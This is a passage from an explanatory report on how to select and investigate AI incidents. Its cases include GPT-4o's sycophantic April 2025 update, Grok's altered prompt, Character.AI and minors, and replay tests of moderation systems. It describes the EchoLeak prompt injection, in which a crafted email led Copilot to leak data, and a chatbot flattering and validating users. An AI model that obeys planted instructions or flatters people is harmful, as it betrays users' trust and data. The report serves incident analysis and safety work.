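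After a first parliamentary inquiry established what had happened, a second had to explain how it could have happened, and could question ministers and officials under oath. Its report, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), treats the risk scores as one cause among many. The law had stopped distinguishing between fraud and honest mistakes. Budget plans counted on recovered money, which encouraged officials to look for fraud where there was none. The administrative courts knew how badly people were suffering and didn't protect them. The committee also found that MPs and journalists had helped to drive the harsh policy, and a database built from news articles is unlikely to include the journalists' role.

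An official inquiry can be wrong, as the Ombudsman's clearance of Robodebt shows. The Royal Commission later recommended stronger powers for the Ombudsman and a legal duty on departments to assist. Inquiries can also disagree. The Royal Commission referred six people to the anti-corruption commission, which found corrupt conduct by only two. Anyone who prefers cases with an inquiry should therefore check what evidence the investigators could see. Even the Royal Commission found so little direct evidence that it had to rely heavily on emails and briefs, which is a strong reason to choose cases whose written records survive.

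### Whether simple automation belongs here

Robodebt's place among AI cases is debatable, because its software did arithmetic that anyone could do on paper. The lawyer Raymond Sun, quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, says it was "not technically an AI system" but thinks the Robodebt report's recommendations on automation may still be relevant to AI regulation. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* chapter, part of a Senate inquiry into AI, covers any computer system that automates all or part of an administrative decision, including one that only makes a recommendation to an official.

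Australia's Robodebt scheme is a very useful comparison case, although it shouldn't be counted as an AI incident and can't be used to learn about training data or persuasive chatbots. Robodebt and the Dutch scheme used different software in different legal systems, but both demanded money from large numbers of people who didn't owe it. Robodebt did so without sophisticated technology, so such technology can't be necessary for this kind of harm. Both schemes were under pressure to save money, and both put the burden of proof on the accused.

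Some of the lessons won't carry over to language models, however. The Royal Commission recommended publishing the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them. One page would have been enough to expose the error in Robodebt, but publishing the billions of numbers inside a language model would do far less to help an expert understand why it turned someone down.

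### Controversy and silence

News reports are a poor source on technical causes, but they record who objected to a case and who responded. Richards and colleagues argue that public controversy and unexpected silence are both informative.

Richards and colleagues' main example of controversy is the case of the AI-made nude images at a New Jersey high school, for which the AIID holds 21 reports of responses. After the parents organised, the state set out to draft new laws and two members of Congress reintroduced a bill. Nobody had identified a developer or a deployer, and Richards and colleagues think people demanded legislation because there was no one to hold responsible. The debate concentrated on punishing perpetrators and largely ignored how social media platforms help them hide their identities.

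The lack of responses was most striking where governments had harmed the public. These incidents included wrongful arrests, and the organisations responsible were known, yet the researchers found only one response, the rule change in Detroit. They found none where a business had deployed another company's language model. Both findings rest on the 48 incidents that editors had tagged as having a response, so a few more tags could change the pattern.

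Silence is also harder to interpret than an uproar. People may accept what happened, they may have no way to complain, or the database may have missed their complaints. According to the inquiry committee, quoted in NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024), the Dutch fraud hunt went on for years largely unnoticed because the political climate was so harsh. An investigator who had noticed the silence early could have asked the parents whether they had complained, and to whom. It helps to write down who would normally object to each shortlisted case and check whether they did.

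### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a team can afford to investigate only one of two cases. Case A affected 1,000 people and has a 10% chance of yielding a usable lesson, because few records survive. Case B affected 10,000 people and has a 60% chance. A rough way to compare them is:

value = chance of a usable lesson × people affected × severity per person

This gives 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 times the severity for A and 0.6 × 10,000 = 6,000 times the severity for B. B therefore scores higher unless the harm to each person was over 60 times as severe in A as in B. That could be true if people in A lost their life savings and people in B lost an afternoon.

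The threshold is only as reliable as the guesses used to calculate it. If A's chance of a lesson were 30%, the threshold would fall to 20. If instead B cost ten times as much to investigate as A, A would be better value for money once its harm was more than six times as severe as B's.

The sum also leaves out whether anyone could act on the findings and whether they would be new. A tenth investigation of cloned-voice fraud, for example, will probably repeat the first nine. The sum also counts only people whom a case has already affected, although lessons are meant to protect people later. If A involves a kind of AI agent that companies are just beginning to deploy and B a feature that they are withdrawing, A's 1,000 people may be the first of millions. How far lessons apply to more capable systems is a separate question, but a team should at least note its guess next to the sum.

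### Three ways to choose badly

Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were, which draws investigators to cases in which somebody predicted the disaster. The anti-corruption commission had to decide whether Scott Morrison, the minister who took the Robodebt proposal to his colleagues, should have realised that it was misleading. It noted that the proposal was one of 51 in his department's budget submission, and that ministers dealt with these and other departments' proposals within six weeks of meetings. It concluded that he had relied on his department's advice, as ministers were expected to do. A case file shows hindsight bias if it quotes the one warning that came true but leaves out how many others the same people received that year. The best protection is a dated list of what each person had seen.

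A team that studies only failures can't tell a cause from a common circumstance. Suppose that eight out of ten harmful chatbot launches were rushed. This suggests that rushing contributed to the harm only if harmless launches were rushed less often. Levy allows an exception for claims that a condition is necessary. For example, one case of a chatbot harming a healthy user is enough to refute the claim that chatbots harm only users who were already ill. Otherwise, if every case on the list ends the same way, adding a near miss and a case in which a safeguard worked would fix the problem. It would also help to set a few cases aside for testing explanations, because a team can't test an explanation on the cases that suggested it.

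A famous case comes with plenty of material, but a team that follows the headlines will end up with recent cases from a handful of well-known companies. The number of reports attached to an AIID incident is also a poor measure of public interest. Richards and colleagues found that a single contributor often submits many of them, and one contributor told them that the search ends when new articles add nothing or time runs out. A team that follows the headlines will also struggle to say what question each case is supposed to answer. Levy notes that researchers no longer accept historical importance as a reason for choosing a case, unless the aim is to explain that case for its own sake. A team can guard against choosing cases without a clear question by writing one sentence for each case before the work starts, stating which finding would change its mind about something.

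## Finding out why a case happened

The OECD's *Grok AI chatbot spreads false white genocide claims and Holocaust denial* (2025), an entry in its incident monitor, attributes Grok's unprompted claims of May 2025 to a "glitch" in a malfunctioning chatbot. That fairly summarizes what users saw but doesn't explain why it happened. Someone might have trained the model on slanted material, changed its instructions or connected it to a poor source of news. All three could produce the same answers, and each would need a different remedy. An engineer can't work out what to change from "the model made an error", because that description fits all three.

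A finding is useful when it identifies a *contributing factor*, a condition in the model, its setting or the surrounding organisation that made the case possible or worse. Most cases have several. An investigator can start with the people who should have prevented the harm or with the AI system that produced it, but will usually need to examine both.

### Missing and unenforced constraints

Nancy Leveson is a pioneer of system safety, a branch of engineering concerned with accidents in complex, software-controlled systems. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven of her lessons to AI. One is that nearly all serious software accidents over twenty years came from flaws in what the software was required to do, rather than from coding errors.

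Leveson therefore looks for *safety constraints*, limits that a system must stay within. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) summarises her model, STAMP, in which regulators constrain companies, managers constrain daily operations, and operators constrain the machine. Instructions travel down this hierarchy and information travels up. Accidents happen when a constraint is missing or unenforced, or when the information needed to enforce it is missing, wrong or late.

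Applied to a single case, the method looks roughly like this:

1. Describe the state that the system should never have been in, and write down the constraint that would have ruled it out.
2. List everyone who could have enforced that constraint, from the regulator to the person or software operating the system.
3. Check four conditions for each of them. Did their goals include the constraint? Could they act? Could they see what the system was doing? Did they have an accurate picture of how it worked and whom it affected?
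4. Work out how their control failed. They may have done something unsafe, done nothing, acted at the wrong time, or stopped too soon or too late.

Dobbe applies the four conditions to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The risk scores drew on illegitimate information, the system took no account of what a false accusation would do to a family, and it had no safeguards against false accusations. The authority did have the power to act, which made these three failures far more damaging.

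### Factors in the system and its setting

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, start closer to the machine. They wrote their framework for agents, but much of it also suits chatbots. It has three groups of causes:

- *System factors* stay the same from one use to the next. They include training data and feedback, learning methods, the *system prompt* (the developer's standing instructions) and the *scaffolding*, the code that connects a model to its users and tools.
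- *Contextual factors* belong to the particular occasion: the task, the tools and the information available.
- *Cognitive errors* are visible failures to notice something, understand it, choose sensibly or carry out an action. The term does not imply a human-like mind.

System and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors, which are the last step before the harm. Someone who stops at "the model made an error" has found that last step but not the factors that led to it.

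Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, the flaw that let a crafted email extract confidential data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. The scaffolding failed to filter the email or block the leak (a system factor), and an attacker had put the email in an inbox that Copilot could read (a contextual factor). The public record doesn't show which cognitive error occurred. Copilot may have mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's, or recognised that they weren't the user's and followed them anyway. Training a model to recognise such instructions would help only in the first case.

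Leveson's method is better at finding management failures, because Ezell and colleagues' categories have no obvious place for a rushed launch or an ignored warning. Their method is better at directing an engineer to the right part of the system.

### Which records to keep, and for how long

| Evidence | What it can show | How long to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, outside information, reasoning, answers and timestamps | Contextual factors and cognitive errors | A default period; longer after an incident or in risky uses |
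| Records of tools, including permissions and errors | Contextual factors | As long as the conversations they belong to |
| Change logs for training, prompts and code | System factors | For years after the version's release |
| A working copy of the exact version, with its settings | Whether the behaviour returns when someone changes one factor | For years after the version's release |
| Test plans, results, objections and approvals | Missing or unenforced constraints | For years after the version's release |
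| Complaints and monitoring reports, and who read them | Missing or late information | For years after the version's release |

Ezell and colleagues recommend the first four kinds of record, and Leveson's method also needs the last two. Neither approach specifies how long to keep records. Ezell and colleagues cite Anthropic's default period as an example. In 2025, Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days, or up to two years if it detected a breach of its rules. Ezell and colleagues would extend the period whenever an investigation needed it. Some approved customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing, which may make a full investigation impossible.

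Thirty days is a short time to keep records of cases of influence, which may come to light months later. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes a lawsuit that a Californian couple filed in August 2025 over their son's suicide that April. Under a 30-day rule, a company would have deleted its copies of ordinary conversations from April by the end of May. Keeping everyone's conversations for years would seriously intrude on privacy, but keeping change logs, test results or a copy of the model would hardly do so.

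On the first day of an inquiry, investigators should ask for records to be preserved. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that news organisations suing OpenAI have accused it of deleting ChatGPT logs. The allegation comes from a copyright case, but a dispute over missing logs could also stall an inquiry into influence.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The chatbot became noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that its replies were aimed too much at pleasing the user. It flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea "has potential".

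OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. A few days later it published a much fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Willison (2025), a software developer, criticised the first as "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good report on a service outage.

In the stage of training that shapes a chatbot's manner, the model writes answers, *reward signals* score them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The April update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

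A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 with users, while a flattering answer scores 0.4 and 0.9. If *w* is the weight of the users' ratings, then:

total score = (1 − w) × primary score + w × user score

At a weight of 0.4, the frank answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.60. At 0.6, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.62. The scores are equal at 0.5, so two changes that each look harmless could together reverse the ranking. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI did not publish the real weights.

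The results of OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, as did those of its *A/B test*, in which a small share of users tried the new version. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. But some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

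OpenAI went ahead with the release because it gave more weight to favourable numbers than to a few people's impressions. It later described this as "the wrong call".

Users complained almost at once, and by Sunday OpenAI accepted that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday it began to restore an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

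OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when it cannot measure them precisely. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early and announce even subtle changes.

### What the company's account left out

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of them anonymously. Their report matches OpenAI's account of the main events but adds three things that change the analysis.

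Four employees said that users in the A/B test were more likely to return to the new version every day. OpenAI had mentioned only that such tests examine "usage patterns". A version that people come back to may be more useful or merely more flattering, and it is impossible to tell which from the return rate alone.

OpenAI also wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing. Three employees said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss this problem. Both statements could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests, but they describe different failures in Leveson's terms. Either nobody had named the problem and managers lacked information, or the team had named it and managers overrode that information.

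The third addition is that the rollback may have restored a version that was already too flattering. OpenAI described that version, the update from late March, as more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. This also weakens the explanation based on ratings, because a signal that OpenAI introduced in April can't be the whole cause if the March version was already too flattering.

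### The findings in both frameworks

| Finding | Leveson: what failed | Ezell and colleagues: which factor | What outsiders can't check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery in itself triggers no legal duty to report | Regulators: no constraint | No listed category | Little, since the laws are public |
| Users' ratings weakened the primary signal | Training team: constraint unenforced | System: feedback and learning method | The weights, and the effect of each change alone |
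| No release test measured sycophancy | Managers: information missing | No listed category | What OpenAI's researchers had already measured |
| Managers launched despite the testers' doubts | Managers: constraint unenforced | No listed category | What the testers wrote and who read it |
| OpenAI had underestimated how many people sought personal advice | Managers: inaccurate picture of use | Contextual: task | How common such conversations were |
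| The chatbot praised poor ideas | Chatbot: unsafe action | Cognitive: decision-making | How often, and to whom |
| OpenAI restored the March version | Managers: correction stopped too soon | System: earlier training remained | How sycophantic each version was |

OpenAI already had a rule against sycophancy. The former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2025) that the document setting out how the company's models should behave has a whole section against it. But OpenAI lacked a test that enforced the rule, or a tester with the authority to stop the launch.

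The best way to confirm the technical cause would be to repeat the training several times, leaving out one change each time, and measure how sycophantic each resulting model is. Only OpenAI could do that. Outsiders can't properly test the old versions. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) found that the latest fixed copy of GPT-4o that OpenAI offers to software developers dates from November 2024. In February 2026 the company also withdrew the service that had provided the version then used in ChatGPT.

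Fortune reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompt before and after the rollback, and pointed to differences that might explain the flattery. But OpenAI had changed the prompt on Sunday night to suppress the problem, so any difference could be part of the fix rather than a cause of the flattery.

### Users' attachment to the model

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company brought the old model back as an option. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from nine days of the protest. About 27% of the posts expressed a personal attachment to the model, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. The posts show what the protesters felt, but they came from only 381 accounts, so we can't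 use them to estimate how many users felt the same.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. One reason it gave was that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day (OpenAI, 2026). ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of daily users, so that is hundreds of thousands of people.

People had many reasons to like GPT-4o, which had been the default model for 451 days by Wu's count. The April update was live for less than a week, so it would be wrong to attribute this attachment to it. Some objections also had causes other than dependence. Someone whose business relied on the model had an ordinary customer's complaint about losing it without notice.

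But attachment does make a case harder to correct. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe similar pressure inside the company. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Leveson's sixth lesson is that systems tend to drift towards higher risk, and research that Dobbe cites found this drift most likely where pressure to save money dominates. Competition for users could have the same effect, so an investigation that ends with the rollback would miss the conditions that could lead to a similar case.

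### Grok's altered prompt

The gaps in the Grok case are almost the reverse of those in the GPT-4o case. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) quotes xAI, Grok's developer, as saying that an "unauthorized modification" to the chatbot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. In Ezell and colleagues' terms, this is a system factor, and a much simpler one than a mixture of reward signals. A prompt is text, so an engineer can compare the old and new versions line by line. Grok's replies on the topic stopped within a few hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, and many were deleted, which left outsiders with screenshots.

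*Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’* (Nolan and Smith, 2025) reports that when reporters asked Grok for an explanation, its answer cited instructions from its creators. This fits the company's statement, but it is weak evidence because chatbots can produce a plausible account of their own behaviour whether or not it is true.

The organisational causes remain unclear. IT-Online quotes xAI as saying it conducted a "thorough investigation", but the company did not disclose who had changed the prompt or why. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that this person got around the existing review process, and that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an episode in February. In Leveson's terms, the constraint existed, but the company failed to enforce it twice in about three months. Saying that an employee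 broke the rules is therefore not much better than saying that the model made an error, because it doesn't explain how one person could alter what a chatbot told the public without anyone else's approval.

xAI promised to publish its prompts, tighten its review and monitor Grok's answers around the clock. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler, and PolitiFact links this to its training material and to instructions that xAI had updated and published. A stricter lock on unauthorised edits would not stop trouble that comes from authorised ones.

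### The Uber crash and the limits of technical vocabulary

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to identify a person crossing outside a crosswalk, and the test driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, had been looking at a phone. Most early coverage focused on one of these failures.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2020) compares the crash with the terms that AI researchers use for safety problems. The closest is *absent supervision*, in which the person who should correct a system isn't in a position to do so. Uber's managers could already review what drivers had been doing, but the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigated the crash, found that "they rarely did so". An engineer who accepted the diagnosis of absent supervision might add a way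 to monitor the drivers, which Uber already had.

Two of their other cases follow a similar pattern:

- In a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the driver could override the car at any time, so it met the technical requirement of *safe interruptibility*. But he had come to rely on the automation and wasn't ready to act. The NTSB found that the car's way of checking his attention was ineffective.
- A Texas cancer centre invested $62 million in IBM's Watson, and the result was often too general to help doctors. Researchers might describe this as a problem of *scalable oversight*, where checking a system against its real goal is too costly. Here, privacy law had kept patient records out of reach, so IBM's system learned from guidelines and journal articles.

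The technical terms are accurate, but they leave out whether anyone uses a safeguard, what users believe about the system and who gains from taking the risk. In the GPT-4o case, too, "a badly designed reward" describes the training well but can't explain why the launch went ahead despite the testers' doubts.

Raji and Dobbe simplify the Uber case slightly when they give the company's "inadequate safety culture" as the official cause. Dobbe's chapter is more exact. It reports that the NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and listed poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and a lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, all of them consequences of that culture. Blaming only the company instead of only the driver would still reduce the case to a single cause.

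The researcher Macrae drew the 24 sources of risk mentioned earlier from the public reports on this crash. An equally long list for GPT-4o or Grok would be mostly guesses, because the only public sources are the companies' statements and the work of journalists.

### Single causes, blame and self-investigation

Dobbe uses the term *root cause seduction* for the temptation to look for one cause of a complex accident. At least three things might have prevented the GPT-4o release: weighting the rewards differently, testing for sycophancy and giving testers the right to block a launch. Calling the lack of any one of them the root cause would only take attention away from the other two.

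The opposite danger is a list of causes that never ends, since one can always go on to competition, investors or the culture of an industry. The analysis can sensibly stop at a factor that an identifiable person or body could change and for which there is evidence. The method also doesn't measure how much each factor mattered. Measuring that takes an experiment, such as the repeated training runs described above, or a comparison with launches that went well.

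Leveson's last lesson is that blame undermines safety, because people who expect punishment will hide what they know. Dobbe recommends a *just culture*, an idea from the safety researcher Sidney Dekker. An organisation decides in advance how it will deal with mistakes, who will judge them and how people can appeal, and keeps this process separate from performance reviews. This suits the testers and managers at OpenAI, who made a judgment that looks worse in hindsight. It suits the Grok case less well, because if someone deliberately used a chatbot to spread a political claim, discipline is reasonable and the public has an interest in knowing who it was. xAI could pursue those matters separately from finding out why its review failed.

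A company that investigates itself has the logs, the model and the staff, and can publish within a week. In its second account, OpenAI was unusually frank and admitted a bad decision as well as a technical fault. Few companies publish anything. Richards and colleagues found a tagged response to only 5.8% of new incidents in the AIID since 2023. But a company also decides where its investigation begins and ends. OpenAI began with the April update and so left out the March version. Popchanovska and colleagues argue that corporate denial blocks the information that regulators, courts and the public need in order to act. A candid report with a narrow scope can also block that information, and this is harder to notice than a denial.

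An outsider can list the questions that the company's account leaves open and the document that would answer each. For GPT-4o, those documents would include the reward weights, the testers' notes, the Slack channel messages and the A/B test results. Some of this may come out in court. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate suits by eight state attorneys general, who cite sycophancy as evidence that the company tried to make users dependent. These are allegations, and lawyers on both sides will select documents to assign or deflect blame, so someone looking for missing constraints will also have to read the documents the lawyers don't select.

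## Turning lessons into safety measures and checking that they work

Engineers cannot act on the finding that OpenAI's release tests did not measure sycophancy until they know which conversations to test, how much sycophancy is too much and who can stop a launch when the result is bad. Writing down the answers turns a contributing factor into a *requirement* that a system can meet or fail.

A requirement based on the Dutch voting advice case might read: "When a Dutch user asks which party to vote for, the chatbot names no party and links to an independent voting guide. Testers try this in 1,000 conversations, including 200 in which the user insists, and a single failure blocks the release." This would be better than requiring the chatbot to be "politically neutral", because any company can say that its chatbot already is.

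The numbers are examples, but they determine how much the test can show. If a system passes all of *n* tests, its true failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *n* with 95% confidence, which is 0.3% for 1,000 tests. If 100,000 voters ask for advice, up to 300 could still get a party's name. The calculation assumes that real users ask in the same ways as the testers.

The wording also reflects a policy choice, since it follows the Dutch authority's call for chatbots to stop serving as voting guides. A company that wanted to keep giving voting advice would need a different requirement, such as recommending the best-matching party equally reliably whichever party that is.

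A requirement should also cite the case behind it. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, call this *traceability*, meaning that people can follow a system's design and behaviour back to the decisions that produced them. Software tools save every version of the code automatically, but developers record their reasons for changing a goal in scattered notes, if at all. An engineer who joins two years later may delete an odd-looking rule about voting guides because nobody remembers the election that led to it.

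### Choosing where to act

The same requirement can lead to measures at four levels.

| Level | Measure for voting advice | What favours it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Train the model to recognise such requests and refer users elsewhere | The fault appears in every product built on the model | It may return with the next version |
| Product | Add an instruction and a link to a voting guide | It is quick to introduce, test and reverse | It covers one product |
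| Organisation | Let an election specialist block a release | Somebody saw the problem and managers overruled them | Outsiders can hardly check it |
| Law | Require an independent audit before each election | A company that acts alone would lose customers | It is slow, and companies may comply only on paper |

Many governance frameworks focus on the model. Their supporters argue that one change to the model protects people in every later use. This is a good argument when the outputs are harmful in almost any setting. But according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, making one component safer may not reduce the harm. After Hurricane Katrina, the authorities built a $14.5 billion flood control system, but weak public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the nearly 1,400 deaths. The essay recommends mapping everything that contributes to a harm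 before deciding where to intervene.

It also borrows a useful idea from the car industry, where manufacturers must allow for "ordinary abuse" of a vehicle even if the contract forbids it. Long conversations can weaken a chatbot's safety training, and people will have them regardless of the terms of service. A company that bars children should likewise expect some to lie about their age.

### What organisations say they have done

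Popchanovska and colleagues studied how people and organisations respond to AI incidents. They took 9,705 entries from the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor, each represented by one news article, and used a language model to extract the reported responses. The model found none in 2,803 entries. The researchers classified 6,893 of the rest, starting from an MIT list of 23 types of safety measure drawn from published frameworks.

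Many responses did not fit the list, so the researchers added nine types, seven of them in four new categories:

- corrections and restrictions, such as switching off a feature;
- action by courts, police and regulators;
- financial and market measures, such as compensation or removal from an app store;
- avoidance and denial.

The nine added types make up 37% of the labels for the AIID and AIAAIC and 42% for the OECD's monitor. Two of them, investigating an incident and providing training or support, belong to MIT's existing categories. The other seven, which form four new categories, account for 21% to 29% of the labels. Denial alone accounts for about 1%, which is probably too low because articles seldom cover companies that stay silent.

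The frameworks MIT used describe measures a company can plan for itself, so they largely leave out courts, regulators and customers. The study shows that these outsiders often appear in public accounts of AI incidents, but it can't establish that lawsuits are more common than retraining a model, since journalists hear about lawsuits and rarely about retraining.

The labels also don't show whether a response took place or worked. The technology site CNET told its staff in January that it would stop using AI to write articles, but by February it was reportedly preparing to start again. One entry counts as denial because an executive answered a protester with "I heard your protest, thank you". Popchanovska and colleagues say that they recorded reported responses, including promises, and left effectiveness to later research.

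*RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study, reviewed public failures of chatbots and similar applications and found that 69% led to no operational change, 19% to a repair and 12% to a complete shutdown. This is compatible with the larger study, where about 71% of entries contained some response, because an apology or a lawsuit counts as a response even if the chatbot doesn't change.

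### Character.AI and its users under 18

On Character.AI, people talk to chatbot characters that other users have created. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into sexualised conversations and prompted his death, according to the ABA Journal's *Google and chatbot maker settle lawsuit*.

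On the day of the lawsuit, the company introduced changes to stop chatbots from having sexual conversations with minors, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. It also said it had hired a head of trust and safety and a head of content policy. Later it added a tool for parents, filtered the characters available to teenagers and began notifying users of the time they had spent. Meanwhile, a federal judge refused to dismiss the case on free speech grounds, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google, Character.AI Move Toward Settling Teen Harm Lawsuits*.

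The largest change came on 29 October 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November and that the company would introduce an age-checking system. Until then, teenagers could chat for up to two hours a day, and this limit would shrink as the date approached. They could still make videos and stories with the characters.

California enacted SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, on 13 October, according to AI CERTs. It requires operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a published protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the minor at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images. People injured by a violation can sue.

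Character.AI went further than SB 243 required when it ended open-ended chat for minors. The law's stricter duties apply only to users whom an operator knows to be minors, so a company that checks ages will have these duties toward more of its users.

In January 2026, Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas, ABC 17 News reported. The companies did not disclose the terms, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings.

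Evidence about the effect of the 2025 limits is uneven:

- **Introduction.** Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, confirms on its page about the service that users under 18 have had no open-ended chat since 25 November 2025.
- **Enforcement.** *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young users, describes the age restrictions as weakly enforced and easy to avoid with a false age. It reports anecdotally that young people still get in.
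- **Use.** The chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said that the earlier protections had already cost the company much of its under-18 audience and that he expected more to leave, according to BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*. He could not say how many would leave altogether.
- **Side effects.** Researchers writing in Child Magazines' *How do teens really use AI companions?* point out that the ban also ended playful and creative uses.

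None of this measures whether fewer teenagers came to harm. The limits very probably reduced the time minors spent in open-ended chat on this one service. Some minors may have stopped using chatbots, and others may have moved to a service with fewer protections.

SB 243 won't settle the matter soon either. Starting in July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. This is another raw count, which depends on how much people use the systems and how well operators detect crises, as well as on how much harm occurs.

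### Replaying past cases

A company can test some safeguards without waiting for new cases. In a *replay test*, it runs the record of an old case through a new safeguard to see whether the safeguard would have caught it. Le Jeune and colleagues did this with chatbot conversations. They reviewed more than 700 incidents, mainly from the AIID, and found 68 harmful conversations with enough text to replay. They wrote a corrected version of each, in which the chatbot behaves properly. A good safeguard should flag the original but not the corrected version.

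They tested ten moderation systems, products that screen a chatbot's conversations for harmful content. For comparison, they gave three general language models a list of hazards and asked them to do the same job. The table shows a selection and gives counts, because the percentages the researchers call false positive rates are really the share of alarms that were false.

| Safeguard | Harmful conversations flagged, out of 68 | Corrected versions flagged, out of 68 |
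|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 7 | 0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 | 0 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 1 |
| Lakera | 38 | 33 |
| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the list | 60 | 3 |
| GPT-4o, with the list | 61 | 5 |

Of the ten moderation systems, LLM Guard caught the most cases, but it also flagged half of the harmless versions. Most of the systems judged messages one at a time or looked only at the last exchange, so they missed problems that develop over a conversation. They also had no way to check facts, although misinformation was the most common hazard in the collection, at more than a third of incidents. In one case, Meta's BlenderBot called a Dutch politician a terrorist. Nothing in the sentence is offensive enough to trigger a simple filter, and only someone who knows who she is can tell that it is false.

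The language models did much better, though the comparison favoured them. Their list of hazards came from the same collection of incidents, while most of the other systems used their own categories. GPT-4o had also drafted the corrected versions, which people then edited. All these systems date from early 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about today's products. The method is still sound, and a company can repeat it cheaply whenever it changes a model or a filter.

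A flag in a replay is also weaker evidence than it seems. The old conversation is fixed, so nobody learns what the user would have done after a warning or a refusal. They might have stopped, rephrased the question or opened another app. A flag that appears only at the end of a conversation that has lasted for weeks comes too late.

The largest gap in tests for influence is that many harmful patterns, such as the Dutch chatbots' bias, don't show in any single conversation. A test for that bias has to ask the chatbot all the authority's questions several times and compare how often it names each party. Developers can also tune a safeguard to famous cases until it catches all of them but little else, so some cases should stay hidden from the people who build it.

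Simulated users can fill some of the gaps, because they respond to what the chatbot says. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) describes a test of Character.AI with nine invented personas in 25 scenarios. The chatbot's responses were harmful 35.7% of the time, most often when it expressed sympathy for a persona who intended something dangerous. The test gives an idea of what a teenager who enters a false age might encounter, although it did not examine the limits for minors.

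### A procedure for checking a measure

Replays and simulations show what a safeguard can do. To find out whether it reduced harm, someone has to plan the check before the measure starts:

1. **Baseline.** Measure the harm and the exposure beforehand, with a method that someone can repeat exactly.
2. **Expected change.** Write down how large an improvement the measure should bring, by when, and what result would count as failure.
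3. **Comparison group.** Find similar people or products that the measure does not affect. If the company can introduce it in stages, it can choose at random who gets it first.
4. **Recurrence.** Search for new cases with the same cause, and separately for cases with the same harm from another cause. Include competitors' products.
5. **Side effects.** List who might lose something, and ask them.
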